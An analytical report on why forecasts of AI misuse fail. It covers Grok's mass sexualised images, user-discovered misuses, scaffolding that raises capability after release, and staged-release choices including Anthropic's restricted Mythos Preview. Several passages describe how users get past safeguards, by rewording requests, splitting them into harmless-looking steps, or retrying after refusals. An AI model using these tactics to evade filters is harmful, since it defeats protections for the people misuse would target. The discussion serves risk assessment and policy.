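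EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three risk assessment reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

The feature arrived on 29 December, according to The Independent. Two days later Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times the 311,762 in the previous nine. The article also gives an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood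 of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a third estimate, which covers a slightly earlier period.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | More than 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children | People in minimal attire |
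| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3 million of 4.6 million | None |

The first two estimates differ partly because the Center counted men and children as well as women, and covered two more days. It also used a broad definition that included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Both teams used AI to sort the images, and Conger and colleagues checked a selection by hand. None of the three estimates shows how many of the people were real or had agreed to the picture. Some users were presumably editing photographs of themselves.

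The Center's estimate for children is less certain than its overall total because it is based on only 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which the Center scaled up to more than 23,000. Chance alone could make the true number about a fifth higher or lower, and mistakes in judging age could add to the error.

These weaknesses do not change the scale of the problem much. Even if nine in ten of the 1.8 million images were harmless, about 20,000 a day would still have been abusive. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos in total at its peak in 2023.

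X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ) and announced on 14 January that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Some of this fall must have come before the 14 January announcement. X may already have been adjusting the filters, or paying users may have asked for different things.

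The restrictions were incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account on X now mostly ignored requests for bikini images but still produced images with leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images, and AI Forensics found these far more explicit than the ones on X.

The abuse on X continued at a lower level. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and were able to analyse 50,041 in which it had produced an image. A language model flagged 2,643 suspected cases, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 in which someone had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had supplied it. That is 3.05% of the conversations analysed, or 2.94% excluding those in which users seemed to be asking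 for pictures of themselves.

The 65% and 3% figures cannot be compared directly, because the January estimates counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with an explicit request and a real person. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions, and say they cannot tell whether this kind of abuse rose or fell. They also found that nine of the 839 users responsible accounted for a fifth of the cases. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the number of offenders correctly and still been far off on the number of images.

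#### A failure of foresight or of will?

The warnings suggest that xAI lacked the will to act. Fedorczyk argues in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* that the images were no sudden glitch, because Grok had fewer safeguards than its competitors from the start and several earlier warnings had gone unheeded. X also reduced the share of such images from half to under a tenth within about two weeks of launch, so it could probably have done much of this before launch. There was a commercial motive to leave the feature alone, too. Siddiqui and colleagues describe Musk's push to increase the time people spent with Grok, and report that daily downloads of its app rose by 72% in the first weeks of January.

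Musk instead said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that when hostile prompts sometimes make it do something unexpected, the company fixes the problem. This is hard to reconcile with the number of images, or with an employee's estimate that Grok was complying with nine in ten such requests months earlier.

A better objection is that warnings look more prescient in hindsight. Nobody has counted how many equally confident warnings about other products proved wrong. The August letter was also about a setting for making videos, whereas users made most of the images by editing still pictures in public replies. The letter correctly predicted what would happen if xAI let users sexualise real photographs, but did not estimate how many images there would be. The company's owner also advertised the feature by posting a picture of himself in a bikini, which few people could have predicted.

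Even so, a better forecast would probably have changed little, because the people who expected the abuse could not stop the launch. Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's safety teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. But Grok is weak evidence that AI companies commonly lack the will to prevent misuse they expect, because xAI's safety team was much smaller than its rivals'.

Regulators are still examining what X should have done. On 12 January, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had reached no finding by its October update. The European Commission announced a similar inquiry into X's assessment of Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An EU ban on AI "nudification"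 tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are the best response when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones vigorously.

### Election disinformation and other harms that fell short

Political disinformation was one of the first harms people expected from generative AI, and the 2024 elections seemed likely to test that expectation.

In the autumn of 2025, the political scientist Solomon Messing told NPR that researchers had "collectively panicked about deepfakes a couple of years ago", but he thought society had not "really decayed" as a result. NPR added that few of the videos had gained traction. Messing's comment is one researcher's impression of deepfakes in general, with no count from any election, so it gives only weak support to the view that the election forecasts were too high. He was also judging tools older than Sora,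 which he said had left him speechless. He said people might be entering an era in which they could no longer believe what they saw.

These forecasts are hard to score, partly because many of them, including those of Brundage and colleagues, did not include a number. A forecaster who warns only of "more disinformation" is right if even one more fake appears, and it is unclear how small the increase would have to be for the warning to count as exaggerated.

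Measuring the effect of disinformation is harder than counting fakes. Suppose five million people vote in an election and the winner's margin is 10,000 votes. A fake that persuaded just over 5,000 people, or 0.1% of voters, to switch from one candidate to the other would have changed the result. A survey could not reliably detect a change that small, because the margin of error is about three percentage points with 1,000 voters and still about 0.3 points with 100,000.

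A count of fakes would miss some effects. A politician might dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, and people might share fakes in private messages that researchers cannot see. These possibilities are good reasons not to call the danger imaginary, but they do not show that the effects were large. The claim that unmeasured disinformation is swinging elections needs evidence, as does the claim that it is harmless.

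A forecast can also look wrong because it led people to prevent the harm. OpenAI did not disclose how many of the GPT-3 offenders it stopped were running influence operations. If few were, its precautions may have deterred people from running them, the operations may have escaped detection, or the threat may have been smaller than OpenAI thought. The cap on output length is unlikely to have been the deterrent, since it had little effect on violations in general, but OpenAI had other safeguards.

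There is firmer evidence of overestimation for other harms, from OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 and from the trial with beginners in a biology laboratory.

### Why public cases are a biased sample

Counting cases like these is a poor way to estimate how often forecasts fail. Suppose a developer lists 40 possible misuses before a launch. Its safeguards stop 25 of them, nobody seriously attempts another 10, and 5 lead to public scandals. Anyone who relies on news reports will see only the five failures, although the other 35 misuses caused no public harm. Unless the developer records failed attempts, even it may have trouble telling the 25 misuses it stopped from the 10 that nobody seriously attempted.

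Exaggerated forecasts are also easy to overlook. When a predicted misuse never happens, there are no victims to complain and journalists have little to report, unless the original warning was as prominent as the ones about deepfakes. The harms that forecasters missed or ignored are therefore much better documented than the ones they wrongly feared, so public cases make forecasters look more complacent than they are.

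Some kinds of misuse are also more visible than others. Researchers could count Grok's images because the chatbot posted them in public. Even so, X declined when Fontana and colleagues applied in late 2025 for data on Grok's risks, so they sampled Grok's public replies through their own accounts. They could not see what people made privately in the app. The public knows about the medical spam made with GPT-3 only because OpenAI chose to write about it, and OpenAI said in the same document that it was still exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents.

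A fair test would take a list of misuses that a developer predicted before release and follow up every entry, including those that never happened. Each entry would need an expected frequency, or at least a range. The Sora 2 system card names its main risks but gives no expected frequencies, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI expected ten abusive videos a day or ten thousand.

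## Why users find harmful uses that forecasters miss

xAI had plenty of warning about Grok, but OpenAI seems not to have thought of racist role-play with GPT-3 until people did it. Users are not cleverer than the specialists who write threat profiles. But there are far more of them, and they go on looking long after the forecasters have finished.

### The arithmetic of many users

Suppose one person in 100,000 would think of a particular harmful use for the photo editor. The chance that nobody in a red team of 100 thinks of it is

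(1 − 1/100,000)^100 ≈ 0.999

The team therefore misses the use 99.9% of the time. If 100 million people have the editor, about 1,000 of them would find it.

| People who would think of the use | Chance that 100 testers all miss it | Expected finders among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | 5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 10 |

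A small team is good at finding obvious harmful uses but will probably miss any particular rare one. Doubling the team from 100 to 200 testers raises its chance of finding the use that occurs to one person in 100,000 from 0.1% to 0.2%. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 300,000 testers. There may also be many such uses. If the editor has 1,000 of them, the team of 100 can expect to find one, while users will find nearly all.

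This calculation treats the testers as a random sample of the public, but a good red team isn't one. If people in some occupation are 1,000 times as likely as everyone else to think of the use, a team of 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding it. But the developer has to know which occupation to recruit from.

Most people who think of a harmful use never try it. If one in 100 does, 1,000 people who think of it will include only ten offenders. That number is trivial for a prank, at least until other people copy it, but it would be disastrous for a weapon.

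### What users know and want

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, found that many ordinary products begin with users who build or alter something for their own benefit. His book *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) brings together studies in which between 10% and nearly 40% of users in various fields had developed or modified products, although about half of the studies did not measure a representative rate. The rates in national surveys are lower. *User Innovation* (Franke and Lüthje, 2020) reports that between 1.5% and 9.6% of people in ten countries had done so in the previous three years. Even at the lowest rate, 100 million users would include 1.5 million innovators. Presumably almost all of their innovations were harmless, so these figures are not estimates of how common misuse is.

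Von Hippel explains the pattern with "sticky" information, which is hard to move from where it arose. Users know their own needs and surroundings in detail, while manufacturers know their technology. As a result, users tend to invent products that do something new, and manufacturers tend to improve products that do something familiar. Retailers, for example, tended to develop new approaches to managing stock, and equipment makers improved the machinery used to carry them out.

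The same division of knowledge would apply to misuse. A shop assistant may know which refund claims the shop never checks, and a pupil knows what would humiliate a particular classmate. Neither needs to know much about AI, and the developer can't easily learn what they know.

Asking users in advance would help, but less than one might expect. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) studied two new machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. Factory staff had reported 27 problems serious enough to merit repair, 22 of which nobody had foreseen. The study traced each surprise to the information that would have prevented it.

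| Why the problem was a surprise | Problems |
|---|---|
| Factory staff knew the relevant fact, but the designers did not | 5 |
| The designers had the information but did not see that it mattered | 10 |
| Users began to want or do something different after installation | 5 |
| Other staff changed the production process after installation | 2 |

One machine used a camera to find metal patterns on circuit boards. It worked in the laboratory, where all the sample boards were green, but sometimes failed in the factory, where some were light yellow. Factory staff knew that the colours varied but did not know that the designers would care. The designers had not thought to ask, and colour mattered only because of the camera and lighting they had chosen.

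Interviews with factory staff could have prevented the five problems in the first row. They would probably not have prevented the ten in the second, because a circuit board has too many properties for anyone to check how each might interact with the machine. The seven in the last two rows depended on changes that nobody had made yet. This was a small study of factory equipment, and its users were trying to make the machines work. But users can be just as inventive against a maker's wishes. For example, owners of games consoles and phones have disabled security features to run home-made or pirated programs.

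Users can draw on local knowledge to make a harmless AI-generated picture alarming. In autumn 2025, teenagers in Round Rock, Texas, sent their parents realistic AI-generated pictures of a homeless man inside the family home, for example on the couch, and the parents called the police. Round Rock Police Department's *Viral social media trend causing misuse of emergency services* records two such hoaxes in one weekend. The pictures were alarming because the teenagers sent them to people who would recognise the room and believe that their child was there. It is unclear whether any developer had anticipated this use.

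People may also find a use without looking for one. Von Hippel and von Krogh, in *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"*, argue that in everyday life people often discover a need and its solution together. Someone notices what a tool can do and only then realises that they want to do it. A threat profile starts with an actor who has a harmful goal, so it is poorly suited to predicting misuse by someone who was only playing with the tool at first.

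Criminals also have more reason than testers to keep looking. A tester gets paid whether or not a fraud would work and stops when the contract ends. An extortionist keeps the proceeds, so it is worth spending weeks to find a method that works.

### Combinations that nobody tested

A developer may test each feature of a product and still miss what people can do by combining several. A product with 20 features and connected tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. Users also add tools of their own that the developer has never seen.

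In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, models that could search the web and crop, rotate and zoom in on uploaded photos. Users on X quickly discovered that o3 could combine these abilities to work out where a photo was taken, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Models Are Surprisingly Good At Geoguessing*. Many people treated this as a game, but a stalker could use it too. Tech Edition (2025) noted that OpenAI's safety report on the two models did not mention location searches.

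Someone at OpenAI may still have thought of the problem despite that omission. In a statement in PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo, Is There Any Hope* (2025), the company said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private information, had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and was monitoring for abuse. OpenAI had therefore foreseen violations of privacy. But a safeguard against identifying a person does not obviously apply to a photograph of the street outside their home.

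Scaffolding can also change what a model can do. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured this for machine-learning engineering, using the same models, hardware and time limits. Letting a model open files and run its own code made by far the largest difference.

Further scaffolding added little. With the strongest models, none of four elaborate published systems beat a single plain coding session. When three copies of a model worked in parallel and exchanged messages, the share of medal-winning results fell from 55.7% to 33.3%. One well-chosen test setup may therefore show forecasters most of what a strong model can do in this kind of work. A good setup does not help them foresee misuse of combinations like photographs and web search, where the danger comes from a purpose the testers did not have in mind.

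### Methods discovered after release

A model can become more capable in use even if its parameters stay the same, because people find better ways to prompt it and better tools to connect to it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed such techniques, along with inexpensive additional training, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each technique, they estimated how much computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most techniques matched the effect of using more than five times as much, and some matched more than 20 times as much. Many groups could afford to develop them, since additional training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

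These figures describe older models, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), stronger models built scaffolding for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without retraining it. The best scaffolding raised the weaker model's average score from 0.49 to 0.91 on questions about what people in a story know, believe and want. The stronger models had access to 5% of the questions and their answers while building the scaffolding.

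Much of the improvement came from ordinary code that handled the steps the model did unreliably. On one of the four sets of questions, the best scaffolding had largely reduced the answers to fixed rules, so it would be misleading to say that the model itself had become much better at reasoning. An offender would care only about what the model and the code could do together. A stronger target model, Gemini-3.5-flash, gained less, which fits what Brilliantov and colleagues found. Old or cheap models may therefore have the most room to improve after release, as newer models become available to build scaffolding for them.

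Users can also get more from a model by letting it work for longer. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute varied the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that models could use on each task. In cybersecurity exercises with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks that would take about 14 hours. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

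A developer that used the smaller budget would have underestimated the length of these tasks by a factor of seven. Even a test with a large budget can become outdated as token prices fall and more people can afford long runs. The effect of extra tokens varies by subject. On a health benchmark, tokens beyond the usual budget made no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

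Tests sometimes miss abilities that a model already has. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with a deliberately simple official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in this setup, and 38.3% with two settings that preserved its reasoning and summarised long histories. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products, so ordinary users had access to a more capable system than the one in the official test.

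Other models have shown similar gaps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. Developers of the open-source toolkit Strands Agents reported a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% in the standard setup. These tests used harmless puzzle games, but a developer testing for a dangerous capability could underestimate a model in the same way. The gap is probably smaller in most tests, because this benchmark's standard setup is deliberately plain.

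Company safety policies do not always cover methods developed after a model is tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 25% on its description of how it accounts for improvements made after training. That company prepares its models for testing with the tools "in the current ecosystem" that an offender might use. It also says it considers whether automated AI research could lead to further improvements, but its tests cannot include tools that do not exist yet.

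### Trying again after a refusal

An offender can learn from each failure. If the photo editor rejects a request, the user finds out roughly where the limit is and can try something else. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half after ten attempts. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, the chance per attempt would be about 7%:

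1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52

At that rate, 30 attempts would succeed 89% of the time. Someone who learned from each refusal would presumably need fewer.

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become harder to make models produce harmful outputs, but that users can still sometimes do so by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A split request is especially hard to detect with a classifier that checks one message at a time, because each step can be harmless on its own.

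A safeguard normally stays the same until the developer updates it, so offenders can keep testing it after release, while the red team had to finish before launch. The developer of a hosted product can respond with an update that affects every user at once. After X restricted Grok, however, users could still get pictures of people in leotards, which suggests that the update was better at blocking particular requests than at addressing the purpose behind them. Developers cannot update the safeguard on a model that people have downloaded.

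### How one success spreads

People don't need ingenuity to copy a trick. Most people would never have thought of the fake intruder, but anyone could repeat it after seeing it on TikTok. If ten people use a trick and every user teaches it to one new person each day, more than 10,000 people will be using it after ten days.

News reports roughly show how fast this prank spread. The OECD's *AI-Generated Home Intruder Prank Causes Emergency Service Disruption in Ireland* (2025) includes a report from 3 October that Irish police were responding to hoaxes. Less than a week later, the OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025) recorded cases in the United States and Britain. Young's *Police warn against pranking people with AI images of homeless intruder* reports that police in at least four US states issued warnings. These dates show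 when the press noticed the prank, so it may have started earlier and somewhere else.

Harmless inventions can spread just as quickly. In the late 1970s, a windsurfer in Hawaii began using footstraps to stay on the board during jumps. The windsurfer, whom von Hippel quotes, said that others in a group of about ten had footstraps on their boards within a day or two. Von Hippel found that innovators often share their methods freely because it improves their reputation, or because they could not have kept the secret for long.

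People have less reason to share a method that makes money. A fraudster who publishes a successful trick attracts competitors and may prompt the developer to block it. Copying is therefore likely to be fastest for pranks and harassment, where offenders want an audience. Their publicity spreads the misuse widely but also makes it easier for the developer to notice.

### Limits on the forecaster's side

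Forecasters also miss harmful uses because of their methods. NIST lists seven challenges in managing misuse, and the right-hand column of the table shows how they apply to the photo editor.

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Models are general-purpose | People use the editor in trades the developer never considered |
| The model is only one part of the risk | The developer can test the fake picture, but not the threat or the payment |
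| Capabilities are hard to predict | A model trained to keep fine detail also turns out to forge documents |
| Offenders are hard to imitate | Testers cannot ethically make fake nudes of real people |
| Test results may not apply to real situations | A picture that fools testers does not fool the victim's family |
| Expertise is scarce | Nobody on the team knows how insurers check photographs |
| Safeguards are brittle and hard to evaluate | A filter that passed every test fails on a reworded request |

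Some of these challenges can also lead forecasters to overestimate misuse. NIST notes that cheap early tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm, and that offenders may already have better tools than the model. The seven challenges are therefore reasons to distrust forecasts in general, whether they predict a lot of misuse or a little.

People can miss problems in unrealistic tests even when they know the relevant facts. One of the factory machines that von Hippel and Tyre studied placed components onto dots of solder paste. The designers knew about the paste but used adhesive tape in the laboratory, because using solder would have meant complying with costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, the components slid sideways off the mounds of paste. Red teams face similar restrictions and often have to replace the most dangerous or abusive part of a task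 with something safer, which may behave differently.

Bengio and colleagues describe a broader "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. They give three reasons. First, many benchmarks do not measure the skill they claim to measure, for example because a model can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions from superficial clues. Second, a good benchmark score may be a poor guide to behaviour in real use. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warmer made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, although their benchmark scores hardly changed. Third, testers cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. Better benchmarks would help with the first two problems but would not remove the third, because people can only write tests for failures they have thought of.

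Forecasters often start from the record of an earlier technology, which can mislead them, as it did when OpenAI expected propagandists to use GPT-3 to write long articles. The designers of the circuit-board machine made a similar mistake when they assumed every board would be green.

Commercial pressure can lead companies to miss more harmful uses. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, likewise argue that competition leads companies to put quick releases ahead of careful evaluation. Neither work measures how many misuses companies miss because they rush. Extra time would help most with fairly common uses. Suppose one person in 100 would think of a use. A team of 100 has a 63% chance of finding it, and adding a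 second team of 100 would raise that to 87%.

### How far developers can close the gap

Most misuse repeats old crimes, so forecasters may seem to miss very little. A list of those crimes would have covered nearly all the cases in the news. The fake intruder is a hoax, and finding someone's home from a photograph is a familiar step in stalking. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent among the documented misuses of AI, and all of these existed before AI.

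This objection is largely right about kinds of harm, since users mostly discover new methods, victims and settings. Broad categories are still useful because a developer can write its rules and train its investigators before the first case, which OpenAI had not done for some misuse of GPT-3. But a category such as "hoaxes" is too broad to specify what a classifier should look for, such as a man on a couch, or to predict how often the misuse will happen.

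Automated red teams are a more serious challenge to the argument from numbers, because a language model can easily propose a million misuses. But a million answers from one model resemble each other far more than answers from a million people do, so the model may still miss a use that occurs to one person in 100,000. For example, the AI assistant in the workshops by Govers and colleagues kept mostly to risks from the model's capabilities.

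Newer models are much better at exploring unfamiliar systems. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. Such a model could probably test combinations of features and reworded requests faster than any human team. If AISI is right that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its work, automated red teams should be good at finding gaps in filters, since they can see whether a request succeeded. But they have no comparable way to check whether a picture would frighten a particular parent. Offenders can use the same models to search for weaknesses.

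Some safeguards don't require developers to list every misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that developers can prevent a model from acquiring certain dangerous knowledge about biological threats by removing it from the training data. Similar filtering can prevent a model from learning to generate sexual images of children. A model that lacks a capability cannot easily help with any use that depends on it, including uses nobody has imagined. The protection may be weaker if users can supply the missing information themselves.

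Removing a whole capability works best when honest users have little need for it. The developer could stop the fake-intruder prank by preventing the photo editor from adding people to rooms, but that would also block family portraits and furniture advertisements. This approach is therefore most practical for a few extreme harms.

Users' advantage in numbers seems the most likely of these causes to shrink, at least for misuses that a machine can recognise. Better test setups should also reduce the surprises from scaffolding. Users' local knowledge will be harder to replace, and people can still copy one overlooked use thousands of times. Changes after release are the hardest to anticipate, because forecasters cannot find out in advance what people have not yet decided to do.

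## Deciding on release when the forecast is incomplete

A developer has to decide what to do with a new capability before anyone knows how people will misuse it. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

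Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this dilemma, and advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct. An AI developer that followed this advice would consider both how likely misuse is and what it could still undo if its forecast was wrong.

### Options from most to least reversible

| Option | What the developer learns | Who bears the harm meanwhile | Can the developer undo it? |
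|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Only what its own tests show | People the model would have helped | Yes, by releasing it later |
| Give access to vetted users | How specialists use it on real work | Anyone harmed by a leak or a dishonest specialist | Mostly, by closing accounts |
| Release in stages | How a growing range of people use it | Victims of the early users | Mostly, but at a higher cost after each stage |
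| Release widely with safeguards | How the public uses it, including offenders | Anyone a user might target | Partly, since customers come to rely on it |
| Publish the weights | Only what others report | Anyone a user might target | No |

The last column is about access to the model, not about harm already done.

A developer that withholds a model can still choose another option later, but it learns little about misuse because the people who would misuse the model have no access to it. Withholding also protects people only until a competitor releases a similar model or someone steals the weights. NIST therefore advises developers not to build a model whose safety depends on secrecy until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

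Vetted access suits capabilities that specialists need but that would be dangerous if anyone could use them. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* describes a programme in which qualifying customers who work on cyber defence would get "enhanced capabilities" in tiers. Everyone else would get models trained to refuse requests that could enable an attack. But if a bank's security team behaves well for a year, the developer learns mainly that the bank is trustworthy, and little about how offenders would use the same capabilities. Vetting would also be little use for the photo editor, because no credential distinguishes a pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate from any other customer.

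A staged release can reveal misuse while it is still small. Suppose one user in 100,000 would misuse the photo editor in a way that is not on the developer's list. There is only about a 10% chance that the first 10,000 users would include such a person. A million users would include about ten, so the developer could expect to see the misuse at that stage and would have ten offenders to deal with, rather than the 1,000 expected among 100 million users. This works only if the developer waits long enough at each stage and the early users resemble the later ones. People who join a waiting list for new software probably differ from the pupils who hear about it months later.

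NIST suggests offering a model through a hosted service before publishing its weights, and starting with a limited audience, such as security professionals who can fix flaws before wider release. It also recommends a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates and the risk it may face, because people keep finding new ways to misuse a model and get around its safeguards. The margin should be larger for more severe or less certain risks. If even a limited release would be too risky, the developer should consider delaying it.

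After widely releasing a hosted model, a developer can still improve its safeguards or withdraw it. NIST says that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the options for rolling back the model or preventing people from sharing and modifying it are "severely limited". OpenAI accepts that anyone considering publishing weights should allow for the ways an offender could alter the model, including by training it further. Testing the model with its safeguards in place is therefore not enough to justify publishing the weights.

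### The case for learning through release

OpenAI follows a policy of "iterative deployment" because it expects AI to progress through a series of steadily more useful systems. On that view, developers can learn from the misuse of each model how the next might be misused, and people have time to adapt to each one. A developer that keeps its models in the laboratory misses these lessons and may then have to release a much stronger system without them. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump from models that solve toy problems to ones that change the world. If that were right, developers would learn little from current models about the one that mattered, and they would do best to practise extreme caution early, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

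The GPT-3 case supports part of this argument. OpenAI discovered the medical spam and the racist role-play by watching how customers used the model, and more time planning for propaganda would probably not have revealed either.

But when a developer learns about misuse by releasing a product, other people are harmed. X took about two weeks to reduce the share of sexualised images that Grok produced, which did not help the women in the pictures already posted. They had not agreed to take part in an experiment and gained nothing from it, while the company gained users and experience. Withholding a useful product also hurts people, though they are harder to identify. A developer can reasonably say that some misuse can be discovered only through release, but this doesn't apply to misuse that its own staff have already described to management.

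The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agrees with releasing current models step by step, but only if the developer uses the evidence from those releases to decide when to stop. A company doesn't meet that condition if it relaxes after every launch without problems and has never said what would make it hold a model back. Mowshowitz thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from GPT-2. OpenAI was testing whether the model was harmless while it could still hold back the full version, even though the fears about it look silly now.

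Mowshowitz also rejects the assumption of steady progress. GPT-3, GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning models all seemed to him like jumps, and he expects the most important jumps are still to come. A single new ability could make a future model more dangerous and also enable it to defeat existing safeguards. Experience with the previous model would then mislead the developer just when they most needed it. He adds that a release can have effects that outlast the model. ChatGPT, for example, set off a surge of investment in AI that withdrawing the product would not have reversed.

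OpenAI does allow for exceptions. If a model's risks were unacceptable even given its benefits, the company says it might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. So the practical disagreement is mostly about whether a developer would recognise such a model in time.

### Why detection cannot replace prevention for catastrophes

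Detection works well against harms that are frequent and limited. Suppose users of the photo editor make 1,000 fake nudes a day, investigators take ten days to notice and fix the problem, and the new filter stops 90% of the fakes. The total for the year is

10 × 1,000 + 355 × 100 = 45,500

Without detection there would have been 365,000 cases, so detection prevented about 88% of them. It came too late for the victims of the first 10,000, which is a good reason to have a filter from the start. Still, a developer that began with a poor forecast could correct most of the error within two weeks.

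A rare catastrophe may have no early cases to learn from, so the first clear evidence that a forecast was too low might be the catastrophe itself. Suppose forecasters estimate that a model creates a 1% chance each year of an epidemic that would kill a million people. The chance of a first year without an epidemic is 99% if they are right, and still 90% if the true risk is 10%. Such a year is therefore almost equally likely in either case, although a 1% risk implies an average of 10,000 deaths a year and a 10% risk implies 100,000.

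Monitoring can still help if an attack takes a long time to prepare. An offender who keeps returning to a hosted model for help gives investigators a chance to intervene before anyone is hurt. But this depends on the offender needing repeated help and staying on a service the developer monitors. The developer can't take back a useful answer once the offender has saved it. For harms of this kind, a developer needs to be confident in its safeguards before release and should treat detection as an extra layer.

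Cyberattacks fall in between. Most intrusions are limited and companies recover, but malware that spreads by itself can do enormous damage before anyone reacts.

### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced this intermediate case in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the model's system card, Anthropic said it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in capabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

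Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. Knowing about a flaw helps an attacker exploit it as much as it helps a company repair it, so it matters who finds it first. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before applying them to one as capable as Mythos Preview.

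#### What restricted access achieved

In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had told the maintainers of open-source software about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The share fixed was likely to rise because many of the reports were recent, but the benefit of a head start depends on how many flaws people repair before it ends.

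A few members of a private online forum also gained access to the restricted model on the day of the announcement and kept using it, though not for cybersecurity, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. The account of what the group did came from an anonymous source. If that account is accurate, the vetting failed to keep the group out, and the lack of known damage was due to who happened to get in.

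#### General release in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, to the public. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had written as recently as 22 May, 18 days before the release, that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for such models.

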